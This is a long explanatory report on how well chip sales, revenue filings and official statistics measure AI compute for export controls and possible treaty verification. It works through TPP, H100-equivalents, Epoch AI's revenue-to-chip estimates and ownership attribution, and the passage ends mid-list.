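# How reliable are national and company disclosures of AI compute for treaty verification and export controls?

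## What compute figures measure and who reports them

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to run the calculations that train and operate AI models. These data-centre processors include Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend line. Companies install and connect thousands of them, then use them or rent them out over a network. Governments, chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers all publish or file figures about these chips. The figures often look comparable when they aren't, because some measure chip sales, some data-centre buildings and some calculations.

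Compute figures are needed most urgently for export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and judging how well the restrictions work requires at least a rough estimate of how many chips China has despite them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates a total but states that public information is too limited to support a narrow range.

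Treaty verification, the other use of compute figures, is still hypothetical. If states ever agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check the others' compliance, and chips are among the few parts of AI that an inspector can count. Chips are made in a few factories, housed in buildings and powered by electricity, whereas anyone can copy a model in minutes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, therefore limits its verification scheme to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

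Two totals of AI compute can differ without either being wrong, because AI chips have no sharp definition and sources count different ones. US export rules list GPUs, TPUs, neural processors and several other types, and mostly exclude chips not designed or marketed for data centres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that reviewed more than 900 products, pointed out that an ordinary central processor would also need a licence if it became fast enough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind many of the estimates in circulation, covers only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei).

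### Operations, precision and peak

A chip's speed is the number of arithmetic operations it completes in a second, usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Data sheets also use TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, and national totals tend to be in EFLOPS, or 10^18 FLOP/s.

A compute figure means little unless it specifies the numerical precision. A chip can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits (commonly labelled FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4). *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains that using fewer bits increases both speed and calculation error. On most AI chips, halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. The Nvidia H100, released in 2022 and now the standard chip for comparison, reaches about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8.

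Those are dense figures. Some makers advertise sparse figures, which assume the chip can skip part of the arithmetic. On Nvidia's chips, the sparse figure is twice the dense one. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) warns that sparsity tends to reduce accuracy and requires extra work in training. The distinction is real, though Qualcomm sells chips and has an interest in how buyers read its rivals' data sheets.

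The peak figure on a data sheet, whether for dense or sparse operations, is a theoretical maximum. Chips in use fall short of it because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. For example, an H100 running a training job at 40 per cent of its peak would achieve about 396 trillion operations per second.

### Two conversions

The US government's measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls:

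TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is simply the data-sheet speed. For an H100 at 16 bits:

989 × 16 = 15,824

At 8 bits the result is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, practically the same. Multiplying by the bit length cancels the gain from lower precision, so a manufacturer cannot move its chip across a legal threshold by quoting another format. If formats give different results, BIS uses the highest and counts only dense values. It takes the speed from the highest claim in the manufacturer's own literature, so the official measure is based on self-reported figures.

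A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for renting out more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing power to Chinese firms. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives 758, which is close to that estimate.

Outside government the common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips, so that a million of Google's TPUv7, each about 2.3 times as fast, make 2.3 million H100e. To convert a national total of 1,000 EFLOPS at FP16, divide by the H100's speed at the same precision:

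10^21 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.01 million H100e

If the 1,000 EFLOPS were an 8-bit figure, it would equal about 505,000 chips, or about 253,000 if it also assumed sparsity. When an official publishes "1,000 EFLOPS" without stating the number precision or whether the figure assumes sparsity, the implied chip count can vary by a factor of four. This habit matters for China's national totals.

### What a single number leaves out

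Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the US tightened its rules in October 2023. Architects' Tech Alliance, in *Analysis of Nvidia's China-Specific Cut-Down GPUs*, lists its specifications as 148 trillion operations per second at FP16, 296 trillion at FP8, and 96 gigabytes of memory that the chip can read at 4.0 terabytes per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one tier of US licensing began. It counts as 0.15 H100e.

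When a model answers a user, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each new piece of text, so reading speed usually limits how fast it can answer. Training is mostly limited by arithmetic. The standard H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second and the H20 about 4. For a model that fills 70 gigabytes, an H20 could in principle make 57 full passes through memory each second and an H100 about 48. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, claimed before mass production began that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would beat the H100 by over 20 per cent at running language models. That is fairly close to the H20's 19 per cent advantage in bandwidth, though few people had used the chip yet.

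ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese buyers acquired 1,495,352 H20s, which it converts to 223,658 H100 equivalents by processing power. By memory bandwidth, the same chips equal nearly 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many. Both figures are valid, but the smaller is more useful for assessing China's capacity to train large new models, and the larger for assessing how many users or software agents it can serve.

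US officials reached a similar view. In April 2025 they told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to a securities filing by NVIDIA (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data) or a combination of the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then paired a TPP ceiling with a memory-bandwidth ceiling. US agencies had earlier dropped a measure of computer speed because it had fallen behind changes in computer design, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). TPP and H100e may well become outdated too, which would be a problem for any treaty meant to last.

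### Five quantities that share a name

People use phrases like "China's compute" or "American compute" to mean at least five different things. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) credits the American cloud company Oracle and its relationship with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, with making Johor, in southern Malaysia, the world's second-largest AI hub. If Oracle owns the Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre, as a cloud company normally would, and rents them to ByteDance, the same chips could be counted as Malaysian by location, American by ownership or Chinese by use.

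| Quantity | What it counts | Country that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | Output of a designer or a factory | United States by designer (Nvidia), Taiwan by factory (TSMC) |
| Chips owned | Chips on a company's books | United States |
| Chips located in a country | Chips physically inside its borders | Malaysia |
| Chips rented | Capacity a customer holds under contract | China |
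| Work done | Operations run over a period | China by developer, Malaysia by place |

The last row measures an amount of work, while the other rows measure stocks of hardware. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of peak performance perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Twenty thousand perform the same number in 45 days, and none when switched off. A developer's report of a model's training compute therefore does not reveal how many chips the developer holds.

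Even the figure in the first row depends on when chips are counted. Epoch AI counts them when they are delivered and ready to install, which can be well before they run anything. It makes no explicit deduction for chips that owners later retire.

Estimates of China's compute depend heavily on whether they count chips by location or by access. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 1.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) inside its borders and that Chinese firms can use about 1 million more remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million for the remote figure. Including remote access therefore raises the total by more than half. Remote access makes up 36 per cent of ChinaTalk's total, while the Institute for Progress put the share at 24 per cent in October 2026, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

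Ownership can also change while the other details stay the same. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* describes a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, roughly 90,000 H100e, through the Southeast Asian firm Aolani Cloud. This arrangement has no American owner to list in the table. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* adds that Aolani would formally own the machines, but it is unclear who is paying for them. Nvidia called the arrangement lawful at the time. The November 2026 rule has since made the location of the customer's headquarters matter as well as the location of the chips.

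### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is a formal statement of chips, sites or uses to a regulator or treaty body, which can check it and hold the declarer responsible. Nuclear inspectors judge a state's declarations by their correctness (whether what it has declared is true) and completeness (whether it has declared everything it should have). Both standards also apply well to AI compute.

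If a state declares ten data centres with a total of 500,000 chips, inspectors can visit all ten and confirm the count. But if the state also runs an undeclared eleventh site with 100,000 chips, the declaration is accurate for the sites it lists and still omits a sixth of the state's chips.

Random checks can detect false entries in a declaration. If 1% of declared chips were false entries, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But checking declared chips cannot reveal a site that the state left out. To find one, inspectors need information that the state did not supply, such as sales records, satellite images or a whistleblower's account.

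Baker and colleagues make much the same distinction between declared and undeclared uses of compute, and they divide undeclared uses into secret work at a known data centre and work at a hidden one. They think states could eventually guard against both with six largely independent methods, from security features in the chips to interviews with staff, but many of the technical methods still need to be built or seriously tested.

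A public record can be complete on one of the five quantities and blank on another. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* locates a site in Johor with an estimated 584,000 H100e, about a fifth of what ChinaTalk estimates for all of China, but lists the owner of the chips as unknown. Verdict reports that the building's operator is the Singapore-based international arm of a Chinese company, and that its largest client is ByteDance, followed by Oracle. Satellite imagery can locate the building but can't show these contracts.

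### Who reports, and which way they lean

The trust a figure deserves depends partly on who would suffer if it were false. No AI treaty yet requires states to declare their chips, so the last row below describes what a treaty would probably create.

| Disclosure | Who makes it | Who can check it | Penalty for falsehood | How the declarer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Company or minister | Journalists and analysts, with no right to see records | Usually embarrassment; investors may sue a listed company | Overstating, to attract customers and capital |
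| Securities filing | Listed company | Auditors, the securities regulator, investors in court | Fines, lawsuits, prosecution | Overstating sales; staying vague about customers |
| Official statistic | Ministry or statistics office | Often nobody outside the government | Rarely any | Overstating, to show progress; understating, if the figure could invite sanctions |
| Export-control filing | Exporter | Licensing agency, customs, sometimes a test laboratory | Fines, prosecution, loss of the right to export | Understating performance and the risk of diversion |
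| Treaty declaration | State | Other parties or an inspectorate, as far as the treaty allows | A finding of breach, sanctions, collapse of the deal | Understating under a fixed cap; overstating if limits start from the declared level |

An exporter can have an incentive to report one figure low and another high in the same certification. Under the January 2026 BIS rule, an exporter that wants to sell certain chips to China must certify that their TPP is below 21,000, which gives it a reason to report a low TPP. It must also certify that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. This gives it a reason to report high US shipments, because every two chips added to the US total allow one more to be shipped to China. BIS commits to confirming such certifications routinely, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample of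 the chips before they leave. These tests can detect a false specification, but they can't establish where the chips will be a year later.

A treaty could create the same problem. Suppose it required every state to cut its stock by 20 per cent, and a state with 800,000 chips declared a million. Its new limit would be 800,000, so it would not have to give up any chips.

Official statistics can also mislead when they are described loosely. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports 55 data centres in operation out of 117 approved projects. The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026), citing a minister, reports that Malaysia "has" 117. A reader of the second article would think the industry was about twice its working size. Both figures count sites, so neither shows how many AI chips the country holds.

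Companies can also decline to answer. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would give any indication. Securities law requires companies to disclose more, but only what investors need. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter to April 2025. The company is legally liable for that figure, but estimating the number of chips sold from it requires assuming a price per chip.

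## Estimating chip numbers from sellers' financial reports

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that an H20 sold for $10,000 to $13,000 that year, which implies sales of between 354,000 and 460,000 chips, or about 53,000 to 69,000 H100e. Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips is based largely on dividing revenue by estimated price in this way, because very few makers publish unit sales.

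The H20 is an easy case because Nvidia reported revenue for that chip alone. Nvidia usually reports only a total for many products, so Epoch AI has to split that total by product before dividing by price to estimate the number of chips.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports data-centre revenue separately from gaming and its other businesses. Until early 2026 its filings also split the data-centre figure into compute (mainly chips and servers) and networking (the cables and switches that connect them). Epoch AI starts from the compute figure for each quarter:

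1. It removes software and cloud income. This is a small correction: about $2 billion in 2024, when compute revenue was around $100 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of compute revenue comes from hardware.
2. It divides the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors each quarter.
3. It estimates an average price for each model from press reports, analysts' notes and the cost of components.
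4. It divides each model's revenue by its price.

As a formula:

chips of one model = compute revenue × hardware share × that model's share ÷ average price

Take Nvidia's fiscal year 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion. If 97 per cent of that was hardware, $99.2 billion remains to divide. Epoch AI gives the H20 about 13 per cent. Nvidia put sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H100, at $11 billion in the last quarter of that year. The rest, about $75 billion, goes to the H100 and its successor with more memory, the H200. (Epoch AI groups these two together as "Hopper", the name of their generation.)

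| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $25,000–32,000 | 2.35–3.01 million | 2.35–3.01 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $10,000–15,000 | 0.86–1.29 million | 0.13–0.19 million |
| Blackwell | $11 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 0.26–0.33 million | 0.65–0.83 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 3.5–4.6 million | 3.1–4.0 million |

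This calculation is simpler than Epoch AI's, which runs quarter by quarter, but it shows where the uncertainty comes from. Investors can sue Nvidia if it misstates its revenue, so that figure is probably close to correct. The price ranges alone leave a gap of about 900,000 H100e between the low and high totals.

The true error is smaller than that gap if Epoch AI has overestimated some prices and underestimated others. But some causes of error would push all the estimates the same way, most obviously server sales. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of its compute revenue pays for casings, power supplies and ordinary processors. According to one cost breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38 per cent more than the eight chips alone. However, a 2023 article estimated that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in only 20 per cent of its data-centre revenue, which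 would put the non-chip parts below 10 per cent of the total. Epoch AI chose price ranges wide enough to cover the effect of server sales instead of modelling the server market.

The H100's price is also less certain than the range suggests. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts estimated the price at $25,000 to $40,000. That September, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, told the Financial Times that Nvidia was selling the chip for $20,000 to $23,000 after recent price cuts. Public listings of H100 servers implied a price of about $35,000 per chip. Large buyers negotiate privately, so nobody outside Nvidia knows the average price.

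### Testing the method against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and what amounted to 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. Epoch AI used a model to estimate the same shipments at 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs.

So the model was 7.5 per cent too high on Hopper and 15 per cent too low on Blackwell. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 6.84 million in the model and 7 million in Huang's figures. They don't cancel in computing power, because one Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e. The model's total is 10.65 million H100e, which is 850,000, or 7 per cent, below Huang's 11.5 million.

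That is a good result for an outside estimate and accurate enough to follow the industry's growth, but it is much less useful for enforcement. A shortfall of 850,000 H100e is nearly half of what ChinaTalk estimates is inside China. The verification scheme that Baker and colleagues describe concerns projects with thousands of chips, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would be about 0.1 per cent of the total Huang disclosed.

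The match on Hopper is also not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI raised the Hopper prices it assumed for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's disclosure, and a higher price lowers the estimated count.

Huang also put revenue from the 4 million Hoppers at $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's allocation gives Hopper about $126 billion, which implies 5 million chips at $25,000 each, too many to round to 4 million, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Rounding, server parts, or software income larger than Epoch AI assumes could each explain part of the difference. Epoch AI also sets sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, at zero for simplicity, so its revenue is counted under Hopper. But one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023, far too little to fill the gap.

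For the Blackwell shortfall, Epoch AI offers three main explanations:

- **It gave Hopper revenue that belonged to Blackwell.** This would fit the direction of both errors, but it probably isn't enough. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers are worth about $8.4 billion at $28,000 each. Moving that sum to Blackwell, at roughly $39,000 a chip, adds about 215,000 chips, less than half of the missing 460,000.
- **Its Blackwell prices are too high.** To reach 3 million chips by this route alone, the average price would have to fall from about $39,000 to about $33,000, the very bottom of Epoch AI's range for the cheaper of the two main versions.
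- **Nvidia sold more of the cheaper variants than Epoch AI assumed.** The model uses prices for Blackwell chips in large rack systems. Standalone chips cost somewhat less, and the weaker B100 less again. In this case the true number of chips would be higher than the model's, but each would on average have less computing power.

Epoch AI has left the difference unresolved, and a mixture of the three seems likeliest.

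Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but its small print explained that he was counting each die (a separate piece of silicon) as a GPU. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, and most buyers and analysts count the whole package as one GPU. The model's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, so rounding can't explain the gap between its estimate and Huang's 6 million. Under Huang's convention, Nvidia's standard rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs would count as 144. Two honest parties could therefore report GPU counts for the same warehouse that differ by a factor of two, unless they had already agreed on what counts as a GPU.

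Nvidia has since made the calculation harder by reporting less about what its customers buy. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the year to January 2026 still lists $162.4 billion of compute revenue and $31.4 billion of networking revenue. In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) replaced that split with one by type of customer, separating "Hyperscale", meaning the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, from everyone else. Figures for the old split are still available for that quarter, as Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* (2026) gives $60 billion of compute and $15 billion of networking.

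Without separate figures for compute and networking, an analyst has to guess networking's share of data-centre revenue. That share was 16 per cent in the year to January 2026 and 20 per cent in the following quarter. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, so those shares would put compute revenue at about $90 billion or $86 billion. The difference equals the price of roughly 95,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, the later version of Blackwell, at the middle of Epoch AI's price range. Executives still give some figures by product. Nvidia's newest platform, Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

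### Makers that disclose less

Google designs its own TPUs and doesn't publish how many it has. It buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders production from TSMC. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number from Broadcom's accounts. In fiscal 2024 Broadcom earned $12.2 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors, and its executives said that 65 to 70 per cent of its AI chip revenue came from custom processors, which is $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Subtracting the $987 million that Meta spent with Broadcom leaves about $7 billion to $7.5 billion in spending by Google. The Meta figure is public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board.

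Next comes a price. Epoch AI adds up what a TPU costs to make (silicon, memory, packaging and other parts) and then applies Broadcom's estimated profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500 at a 60 per cent margin. Plausible margins range from 50 to 65 per cent, so the price could be anywhere from $2,000 to $2,860. Outside estimates of the TPUv7's price differ even more. One research firm put it at $8,000 and another analyst at $13,000, so $1 billion could buy 125,000 chips or about 77,000.

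The mix of TPU versions also adds uncertainty. Epoch AI's median price is $4,100 for the v6e and $12,000 for the v7, and its assumptions about how many of each Broadcom made depend heavily on conversations with experts. Outsiders have no published total to check the result against.

AMD, Nvidia's largest rival in AI chips for general sale, reports revenue from these chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors. It disclosed that AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters Epoch AI has to estimate their share of AMD's data-centre revenue. For the second quarter of 2025, its estimate is 25 to 40 per cent.

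The clearest example of an estimate going wrong is the one for Amazon. Amazon's main AI chip in 2025 was the Trainium2, but the company had not disclosed a total number. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), Epoch AI's original account of its methods, estimated that two large data-centre campuses Amazon had built for the AI developer Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It assumed that this was about half of all those in use. Its best guess for the total was 2.5 million, with a range of 2 to 3 million.

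In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI's original estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure, which fell well outside the estimate's stated range. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure and disclosed the error. At about 1.5 Trainium2 chips to one H100, the correction lowered its estimate of the world total by roughly 730,000 H100 equivalents.

In Amazon's statement, "landed" might mean delivered or running, and the figure seems to describe early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI suggests that these uncertainties could add an error of about 10 per cent. The resulting estimate is still far better than the previous one, but it relies on a single sentence that Amazon did not have to publish.

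For Huawei there is no revenue calculation at all. Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates of Ascend production, and for 2025 they disagree widely:

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| US Commerce Department | not split | not split | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's choice | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

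Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The 910C is more than twice as fast as the 910B, so the total depends heavily on the mix of the two chips. The interval looks too narrow, because a reputable estimate from Bernstein falls below it. Bernstein's figures come to about 390,000 H100e, and to only about 425,000 even with the highest published speeds for both chips.

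The Commerce Department's figure is a quarter of Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggests officials may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, leaving out those with silicon from TSMC. If so, both numbers could be right, but a policymaker who used the lower one to estimate how many AI chips Huawei can supply would still get a figure that is far too low.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes its unit sales, which the others withhold. Its 2025 annual report disclosed sales of 117,436 units, including some small, cheap chips for use outside data centres that Epoch AI has to exclude. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 13,900 of these small chips in 2024 for 6.54 million yuan, or 471 yuan each. In 2025 they brought in 3.39 million yuan, which at the same price implies about 7,200 chips. Subtracting them leaves about 110,200 units of Cambricon's main AI chip,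 the Siyuan 590.

Part of this calculation assumes that Cambricon sold as many AI chips in 2024 as it made. Independent reports said ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s that year, roughly 80 per cent of Epoch AI's total. This is close to the 79 per cent of Cambricon's revenue that came from its largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, which gives the assumption some support.

The estimate of Cambricon's chip count is probably accurate to within a few per cent, but the estimate of the chips' computing power is not. One article gives the Siyuan 590's 8-bit speed as 512 trillion operations per second, or 0.26 H100e. Other reports give 345 trillion at 16 bits, which is 0.35 H100e if the speed doubles at 8 bits, as it does on most chips. The 110,200 chips would therefore total 29,000 H100e by the first figure and 38,000 by the second.

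### What geographic revenue tables show

Listed companies also report revenue by country, but Nvidia's tables are not a record of where its chips went. A change in how the company assigns sales to countries makes this unusually clear.

For fiscal 2025, Nvidia's original figures gave Singapore $23.7 billion and China $17.1 billion, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, a page from a financial data site. In the quarter to October 2025 Nvidia began to assign each sale to the country where the customer has its headquarters, and it recalculated earlier years to match. Nvidia gives the new figures for the same twelve months:

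| Fiscal 2025 revenue | Original basis | Headquarters basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong on the new basis | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | no separate line |
| All other countries | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion, including Singapore |

The change in reporting basis raised China's revenue by 46 per cent and cut Singapore's by more than four-fifths, although no chips had moved. The original basis was apparently the customer's billing address, which would explain Singapore's drop, since a company based elsewhere can have its invoices sent to a Singapore office. Anyone who had read the old table as a record of deliveries would have attributed enough spending to Singapore to buy more than 800,000 H100s, and might have taken this as evidence of large-scale diversion.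 Chips may well have passed through Singapore illegally, but nobody could work out how many from the revenue figures.

Revenue reported by customer headquarters is also an unreliable guide to where chips end up. The headquarters is that of the direct customer, often a manufacturer that builds the chips into servers and sells them on. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping destination may both be somewhere else. Customers headquartered in Taiwan, home to several such manufacturers, accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of the data-centre part of this was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

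Nvidia's revenue figure for China is just as hard to interpret. In the quarter to April 2026, the company recorded $4.55 billion from customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong, although it shipped no Hopper data-centre products to China and had made no sales under its H200 licences. Gaming cards and other consumer products must account for some of the money. But Nvidia's worldwide sales outside its data-centre business were only $6.37 billion, so unless Chinese customers bought 71 per cent of that, some of the $4.55 billion was for data-centre equipment. This could have been networking gear, chips that a Chinese company received abroad, or parts for a Chinese manufacturer that builds servers for foreign buyers. Nvidia reports all of these sales as a single figure, although they have very different implications for export controls.

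In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China was $19.7 billion. Only about $4.7 billion of that came from H20 sales, with $4.6 billion in the first quarter and roughly $60 million later under special licences. The other $15 billion can't be included in a chip count without more information on what the customers bought.

### Checking against factory inputs

Production data offer another way to check the totals. An AI chip needs a processor die cut from a silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and an advanced packaging step that joins them. TSMC's version of this step, CoWoS, is the most important for AI chips. If the world made only enough memory and packaging for 10 million chips, an estimate of 15 million sold must be too high.

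Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses estimates of the number of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025 to calculate how much of each component they would have needed, allowing for defective parts. It then compares the result with estimated world supply. Chips go on sale some time after their components leave the factory, so Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* assigns each component to the quarter in which chip makers used it.

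Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four companies used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply, measured by value, but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced processor dies. Phones and ordinary computers used the rest of the dies. The packaging and HBM shares set a fairly tight ceiling on the four companies' output. If they used 90 per cent of packaging capacity, their true output could be at most 11 per cent higher than estimated. The share of dies sets almost no limit, because output could be about eight times the estimate before the world ran out of them.

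This check starts from the chip estimates it is supposed to test, so it can reveal that they are impossibly high but can't confirm that they are right. World supply is also an estimate, drawn partly from the same kinds of financial reports and analysts' notes. An error of 10 per cent in packaging capacity would remove nearly all of the ceiling's precision. The comparison also excludes Huawei and Cambricon, the chipmakers of most interest to export-control officials.

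Even so, production data did better than the alternative in the one case where a company later disclosed its total. Early in 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would receive 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You and colleagues cited this forecast but thought it now looked too low. Amazon later disclosed a total of 1.4 million, so the forecast had been close. One success doesn't prove the method, but it suggests that packaging records would be worth having. TSMC knows exactly how many packages it made for each customer, while outsiders have to estimate the number.

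Spending on components is less informative about chip numbers. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. Some of that growth reflects more memory per chip, so the number of chips grew more slowly than spending.

### The global total

Epoch AI first published a world total, of more than 15 million H100e, on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That total still included the overestimate for Amazon. By July the total had risen to about 20 million. Sales in 2025 accounted for over 10 million of those, or about half of everything Epoch AI had counted since 2022.

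Growth this fast makes the date of any count important. In 2025, sellers added an average of more than 800,000 H100e a month to the world's stock. Nvidia's financial quarters end in late January, April, July and October, so Epoch AI converts them to calendar quarters by assuming that sales run at a constant rate within each period. The assumption hardly affects a chart of the long-term trend, but it would matter if states agreed to freeze their stocks on a particular day and used sales data to work out what each had at the time.

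For most of Epoch AI's individual estimates, the top of the 90 per cent interval is about twice the bottom, which puts each end within a factor of about 1.5 of the middle. The total should have a smaller percentage error, because much of it comes from Nvidia, for which the evidence is best, and because some of the other errors will offset each other.

The total also leaves out several makers. Meta has disclosed that it uses "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, most of them probably far weaker than an H100. Microsoft has its own design, Intel sells the Gaudi line, and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq sell specialised processors. Epoch AI thinks the chips it omits make up less than 10 per cent of world capacity. It bases this on limited research and on the expectation that it would have heard of anything larger. That seems reasonable, but 10 per cent of world capacity would be about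 2 million H100e, slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips inside China.

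## Tracing chips to their owners and users

The world total of about 20 million H100e measures chips sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides that total among the companies that hold the chips. Google was the only owner of its TPUs until the end of 2025, so Epoch AI credits it with all of them, almost 4 million H100e. It also assigns all Trainium chips to Amazon, which designs them, and all Huawei chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia sells to many companies and rarely says how much any one of them bought.

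### Dividing Nvidia's sales

Nvidia does tell investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers. These are the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data-centre fleets: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Methodology* collects the statements and works out which companies Nvidia probably meant:

| Quarter ending | Share of data-centre revenue | Companies probably meant |
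|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | roughly 45 per cent | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | about 50 per cent | the same four |
| April 2025 | just under 50 per cent | the same four |
| July 2025 | about 50 per cent | the same four |
| January 2026 | slightly over 50 per cent | the same four and Meta |

The percentage hardly changed after January 2025, but it now covers a different group of buyers. Meta accounts for 11 to 13 per cent of the revenue, so the last row means the biggest buyers' share fell. Nvidia also estimates these percentages, because it has to infer the final customer for much of its hardware from purchase orders, product specifications and its sales data.

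To split the total among the five companies, Epoch AI relies on analysts. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3, Amazon for 7.5 and Google for 5.6. Omdia, a research firm, estimated the number of Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch AI averages the two sets of shares and then converts them to chips:

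1. It turns each share of total revenue into a share of data-centre revenue. Data centres brought in about 88 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's 19 per cent becomes 19 ÷ 0.88, or between 21 and 22 per cent.
2. It applies that share to Nvidia's chip sales, leaving out the versions made for China.
3. It adds a few per cent because large buyers pay less per chip.

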